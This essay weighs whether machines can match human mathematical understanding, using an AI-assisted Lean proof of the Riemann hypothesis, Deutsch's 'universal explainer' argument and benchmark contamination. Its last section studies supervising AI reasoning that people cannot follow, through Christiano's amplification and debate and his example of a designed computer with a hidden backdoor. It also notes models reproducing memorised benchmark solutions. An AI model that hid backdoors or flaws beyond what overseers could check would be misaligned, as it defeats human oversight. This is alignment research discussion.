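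The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles Koellner's example of how hard it can be to judge consistency. Because the hypothesis is true, Peano arithmetic remains consistent when we add it as an axiom. But the proof relies on Lean's axioms, which are stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, and mathematicians accept their consistency without a proof from weaker axioms. Penrose can still ask how people recognise that such axioms are sound.

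Penrose's broader view, that mathematicians make discoveries through an understanding no computation could reproduce, is harder to defend. The Riemann hypothesis was the best-known example of a problem that seemed to demand deep understanding. The proof isn't a decisive counterexample, because Alpöge contributed to it, but defenders of Penrose's view can no longer support it just by pointing to the difficulty and originality of great proofs.

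Another response is that the code is not a proof in the full sense. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be shareable and give people insight. Nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's draft in ordinary language is not much help, since it is about 60,000 pages long according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

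Mathematicians had a similar debate after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked too many cases for anyone to read. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) uses that debate to distinguish certifying that a theorem is true from explaining why. The Riemann proof demonstrates the ability to find arguments that pass a strict check, but not the ability to explain them well, which is also part of a mathematician's job. The gap may shrink quickly, since Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Radziwiłł condensed a 49-page quasi-Riemann argument to half a page within weeks, though this was the work of a person rather than a machine.

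### Can training data explain the successes?

A demonstration is convincing only if the computer did what it seems to have done. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can model human intelligence well enough to reproduce it, think many high scores on standard tests are misleading because the answers had leaked into the training data. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

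On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models should not have seen, leading models initially scored about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the difference. They also report that when researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some models could fill it in, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before.

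These are good reasons to distrust a score on a test with published answers, but they have little bearing on the proof of an open problem, which had no published answer to leak. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had shared an unfinished draft of a rival proof with some colleagues. But he avoided using AI, partly because he didn't trust it with his ideas, and his former supervisor says his approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Understanding AI also notes the new proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. This is further evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training.

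They also complain that AI models often grade other models' answers and favour long or authoritative-looking ones. Lean's kernel rejects a proof with even one invalid step, however impressive the rest looks.

The more relevant worry about open problems is selection, since developers may report successes without the failures. When OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company said each result cost under $2,000 but didn't reveal how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Some papers in the October release later needed correction or withdrawal. One checked success is enough to show that a computer can solve a famous problem, but we also need to count the failures to know how reliably it does so.

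Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a "logic system", which they agree equations can capture. Equations can capture the rules that determine which steps are valid, but those rules do not determine which valid steps lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. People choose those steps with their brains, which Landgrebe and Smith regard as complex systems that cannot be adequately modelled. The proof therefore counts against part of their case, although it does not show that programs can cope with traffic or a family quarrel. They accept that leaks and badly designed tests do not show that machine intelligence is impossible.

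### The uneven record elsewhere

Computers are much less impressive at ordinary paid work. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best system then succeeded on 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, the same month as the Riemann proof, Anthropic reported that the leading model, its own Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3 per cent, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

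Understanding AI suggests that skill in mathematics and programming may not extend far beyond those fields, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. At least some of this unevenness arises because a program can check a formal proof automatically, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones work. No comparable program can check whether an advertisement is persuasive or a client will like a floor plan. The Hindustan Times makes a similar point about medicine and materials science, where no equivalent of the proof checker Lean can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

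None of the failures on the index shows that the work is non-computable. A freelancer's finished project is a computer file, and some program prints exactly that file, just as a lookup table could contain every reply in a conversation. The hard part is getting from the client's instructions to a suitable file for projects the model has not seen before. Proving that no program could do this would require ruling out every possible program, and a poor score is evidence about only the few that people have tried.

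A failure can quickly become out of date, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis. On 12 August 2026 Scientific American published Howlett's article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, about Claude's unsuccessful attempt. Alpöge announced the proof 100 days later. The problem's computability hadn't changed since August, but a stronger model, a better approach or both had made a proof feasible.

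Failures are still useful evidence about feasibility. If scores on the Remote Labor Index stopped rising while companies kept adding computing power and training data, that would suggest current methods lacked something important. So far the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, though it may level off well below 100 per cent. Even if it stayed at 41 per cent for decades, we could not tell from the score alone whether the remaining work required a process that no algorithm can reproduce, or whether a suitable algorithm existed but was undiscovered or too slow to run.

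## The same argument used against superintelligence

Deutsch, who argues from physics that artificial intelligence is possible, uses very similar reasoning to conclude that no machine could understand anything that people can't. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies that if another mind were superior only in speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If no automation could make up the difference, he thinks Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, and so appealing to the supernatural.

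| Line | Machines can match people | People can understand whatever machines can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every human capability is either computable or not computable. | A superior mind's advantage is either speed and memory or something else. |
| 2 | If it is computable, a computer with enough time and memory can have it. | If it is speed and memory, people with computers can make up the difference. |
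| 3 | If it is not computable, people have it through some other process. | If it is something else, part of the world is not explicable. |
| 4 | That process is physical, and someone could build it into a machine. | Nothing in the world is inexplicable, unless we believe in the supernatural. |
| 5 | So machines can have any human capability. | So people can understand anything that any mind can. |

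The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is line 3. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory because their brains aren't suited to it, but quantum theory is still explicable, and nothing supernatural prevents them from learning it. Rees could say the same about human brains and some deeper theory.

Deutsch has a better reply, which resembles line 4 of the original argument. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why machines would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch imagined someone born without the part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it. Likewise, if a machine had a special component for understanding something, people could connect a copy to their own brains.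 This may rescue line 5, but only if "people" includes people with machine parts in their brains.

### Computing without understanding

A different problem with line 2 of Deutsch's argument is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives this as the reason some experts think human-level intelligence is special.

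Consider the Ackermann function, which three rules define:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The second rule applies when only n is zero, and the third when neither number is zero. Working out A(2, 1000) this way takes about two million easy steps, which at five seconds a step is nearly a year and a half of full-time work. The answer is 2,003. Someone who notices that A(2, n) is always 2n + 3 gets it immediately, along with the answer for every other n.

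People can also understand something without computing it. The number A(5, 5) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever write it out. But mathematicians can prove that the rules would eventually produce it and explain why it is so large.

People who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would likewise get its answers without necessarily understanding them. They might be like the person in Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing any Chinese. Searle's critics often reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't support Deutsch's conclusion, which is about people, because the person in the room still doesn't understand Chinese.

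### Universal computers and universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create and understand any possible explanation. This is a much stronger claim than that the brain is a universal computer. A universal computer only has to run the programs it is given, which an ordinary laptop could do in 2011 without explaining anything, whereas an explainer has to come up with new ideas. Deutsch doesn't claim that running a program is enough for understanding.

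Patel challenged the claim by pointing to the 21 to 24 per cent of American adults who, by his figures, scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. Many of them can't add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, except for people with serious brain defects. In his view, the others lack certain knowledge and habits of thought, and perhaps any wish to acquire them, just as someone may like the idea of speaking Mandarin but never want it enough to study.

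Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests inherited differences in the brain. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured influence might explain this, such as parents responding in similar ways to children who look alike. That is possible, but if he can blame every failure to understand on culture, motivation or an unknown influence, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his theory.

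He also told Patel that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard, even a chimpanzee could understand quantum theory. Rees was asking what human brains can understand as they are, and the possibility of rebuilding a brain does little to answer that question.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reaches a conclusion close to Deutsch's but takes the opposing evidence more seriously. He asks whether people are universal learners, able to improve their own abilities without limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind, and people may have a similar ceiling at a higher level. On the other hand, mathematicians have found ways to represent four-dimensional objects and predict their properties, even though we can't picture them.

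Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck in their ways and die, but the community keeps their results and eventually replaces mistaken theories. He thinks the average person may fall just short of universality while the community achieves it, so machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively". The history of science gives this view some support, but we wouldn't notice if a concept that no human could form were missing from it. The example also concerns what a community can learn, which may be more than any one member understands.

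### Is a big enough difference in speed a difference in kind?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom points out that each form could eventually build the other two, and that people could eventually achieve as much if they can build any of them. This is close to Deutsch's view about the very long run, but these minds could still differ greatly in what they can do alone or in the short term.

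The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't add intelligence. His example is a dog that thinks faster but presumably still can't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training, though he admits that this is speculation. His more useful example is the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise speech as someone talks, though a faster version could. The slow chip might eventually produce the same transcript, but only after the conversation was over. So extra speed can add a capability when a task has a deadline.

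Time also limits what people can do. Deutsch acknowledged to Patel that two people who will be dead in a century can have only a limited number of conversations, and that we couldn't solve some travelling salesman problems within the age of the universe. But he thinks people can extend their speed and memory as far as any other being can. Patel doubted that this would be easy.

Reading the original computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would use up much of a career. At ten seconds a line, one reading of its roughly 17 million lines would take

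17,000,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 47,000 hours

or about 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. Someone who did nothing else for 50 years could read 36 million lines. A reader who was a thousand times as fast would finish the proof in 47 hours. A thousand ordinary readers could also finish in 47 hours by taking 17,000 lines each, but each of them would have read only a thousandth of the proof.

Human memory is another obstacle, because understanding a proof means keeping track of how its parts affect each other. Fields medalist Peter Scholze told Quanta Magazine (2021) about a proof so convoluted that he pushed on to the end because he doubted he could rebuild it in his head if he stopped, and even then he wasn't sure it was right. Writing everything down would have preserved the steps, but he would still have had to work out how changing one part affected the others.

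Better ideas can save far more time than faster reading. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after the original proof appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, produced with Claude. At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in about five weeks of full-time work. Another version, designed to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines.

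ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* explains why this took more than tidying up. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code automatically, but this removed only about 8 per cent of the original, and the result wouldn't compile. Sernau and Claude expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old divisions between files, and repackaged it. They also replaced some sections with completely different arguments.

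The shorter proof saves a reader as much time as reading the original more than 200 times as fast. This seems to support Deutsch, since it suggests extra speed can make up for a lack of better ideas. But the speed needed depends on the problem. If one mind has a polynomial-time method and another has to try every combination, no fixed increase in speed will let the second keep up as problems get larger. So in practice, the quality of a mind's thinking is more than its speed, even if unlimited time could make up for a lack of either.

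### Will the explanations catch up?

So far, the aftermath of the Riemann proof partly supports Deutsch's confidence that people can come to understand what machines discover. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published an account of the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes an even shorter account by Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December. In six pages, she explains a key idea that connects the hypothesis to a weighted sum over prime numbers, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the hypothesis were false, the sum would sometimes exceed a certain limit, so it is enough to prove that it never does.

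Holtz doesn't prove that part, the hardest step, which remains in the Lean code. Rubinstein's fuller 265-page account also leaves several intermediate results without a proof that people can readily follow. Root.cz mentions two much longer versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, in ordinary mathematical language, but AI did much of the work on them and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for Sernau's versions, and ITHome reported that no mathematician had yet read them all the way through. In early December, James Maynard said that no human fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

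Deutsch could count all this as people using computers to understand the world. He quotes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I". But Einstein decided what to write with the pencil. Holtz had help from ChatGPT even with her six-page note. If an AI system decides which steps are important and how to explain them, readers have to trust those choices as well as the proof.

Before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave two reasons why people might fail to understand an AI's proof. According to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, the proof might be poorly explained, or so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. A poor explanation can be improved, and the physicist Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will become better than people at both explaining mathematics and proving theorems. The Riemann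 proof was rapidly shortened, which suggests that poor explanation caused much of the difficulty in understanding it.

Some theorems really are too complex, at least if we keep to a fixed set of axioms for arithmetic. Suppose every provable formula of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) lines, for some computable function f. A machine could then decide whether any formula was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Church and Turing showed that no machine can do this. So for any computable f, however fast it grows, some provable formula of n symbols has no proof of f(n) lines or fewer, and some short theorems have no proof a person could finish reading.

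New axioms can make particular proofs much shorter, and new concepts can help people grasp the main idea of a long one. But as long as the axioms are consistent and a machine can list them, other short theorems will still have only enormous proofs. This limit applies to machines too, but they can handle longer proofs than people can. There may be theorems whose shortest proofs would fit on a disk but take a person a thousand years to read.

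### Supervising reasoning that people can't follow

Deutsch's question also matters in practice for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers train these systems partly by having people judge their answers. If the judges can't follow the reasoning needed to notice a flaw in an answer, they may approve the answer and train the system to produce more like it.

Around January 2019, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Towards formalizing universality* whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. Two proposed methods for training AI, iterated amplification and debate, seem to depend on the answer. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants and combines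 the results. Developers then train a new assistant to do what the person and the old assistants did together, and repeat the process. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case.

Formal proofs are well suited to this kind of teamwork. A proof is valid if every step is, so a thousand people could check 17 million lines even if none of them understood the whole argument. Judging whether a plan is safe may be harder to split up this way, because two parts that look harmless separately could be dangerous together.

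Christiano calls the property he wants "ascription universality". Roughly, a question-answering system A has it if, for any computation C, a version of A with slightly more resources than C knows everything useful that C knows. Since C may be unable to answer questions, we have to infer its "beliefs" from what it does. For example, we could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position to choose its move. That version of A has to be at least as well informed as C under every reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs.

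To make "better informed" more exact, Christiano imagines an onlooker who learns about the beliefs of both. For every quantity X, such as the chance that a bridge will stand, the definition requires

E[X | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)] = E[E<sub>A</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>A</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)]

where E is the onlooker's best estimate, E<sub>A</sub> and E<sub>C</sub> are the estimates of A and C, and Φ is any simple fact about those estimates. So if A puts the chance at 60 per cent and C's behaviour implies 90, an onlooker who knows both figures should still say 60, because A has already taken into account whatever C knows.

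Christiano gives the example of a computation C that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal system A would know about it. A team that ran C by hand would reproduce the design without noticing the flaw, much as someone can work through the Ackermann function without seeing the pattern. Christiano also wants A to need only slightly more resources than C. So even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand anything, that isn't enough here, because an explanation that takes a century would come long after someone had built the computer.

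Christiano presented this as a preliminary definition, and he didn't prove that any team of people or any form of debate satisfies it. He had no exact test for which ways of inferring beliefs are reasonable. Whether a system satisfies the definition also depends on who the onlooker is. A system might satisfy it for its engineers but not for a user who knows something they don't. He expected the practical versions of amplification and debate he described to need further ideas to be universal.

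Some kinds of reasoning look manageable. If C draws conclusions from a few rules that have predicted well in the past, people can follow the same deductions and see that the evidence supports the rules. Christiano was also fairly hopeful about cases where one AI system designs another, because people who understood the designer's reasons for trusting the new system could build on those reasons.

Christiano worried much more about methods that work without any clear reason. Suppose a search finds a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. The other entries may contain accurate information about the world, but people would have to work out what each row represents. An argument for why the method works could be much longer than the program, or might not exist. Christiano hoped that finding the right interpretation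 would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called this part of his reasoning "pretty speculative".
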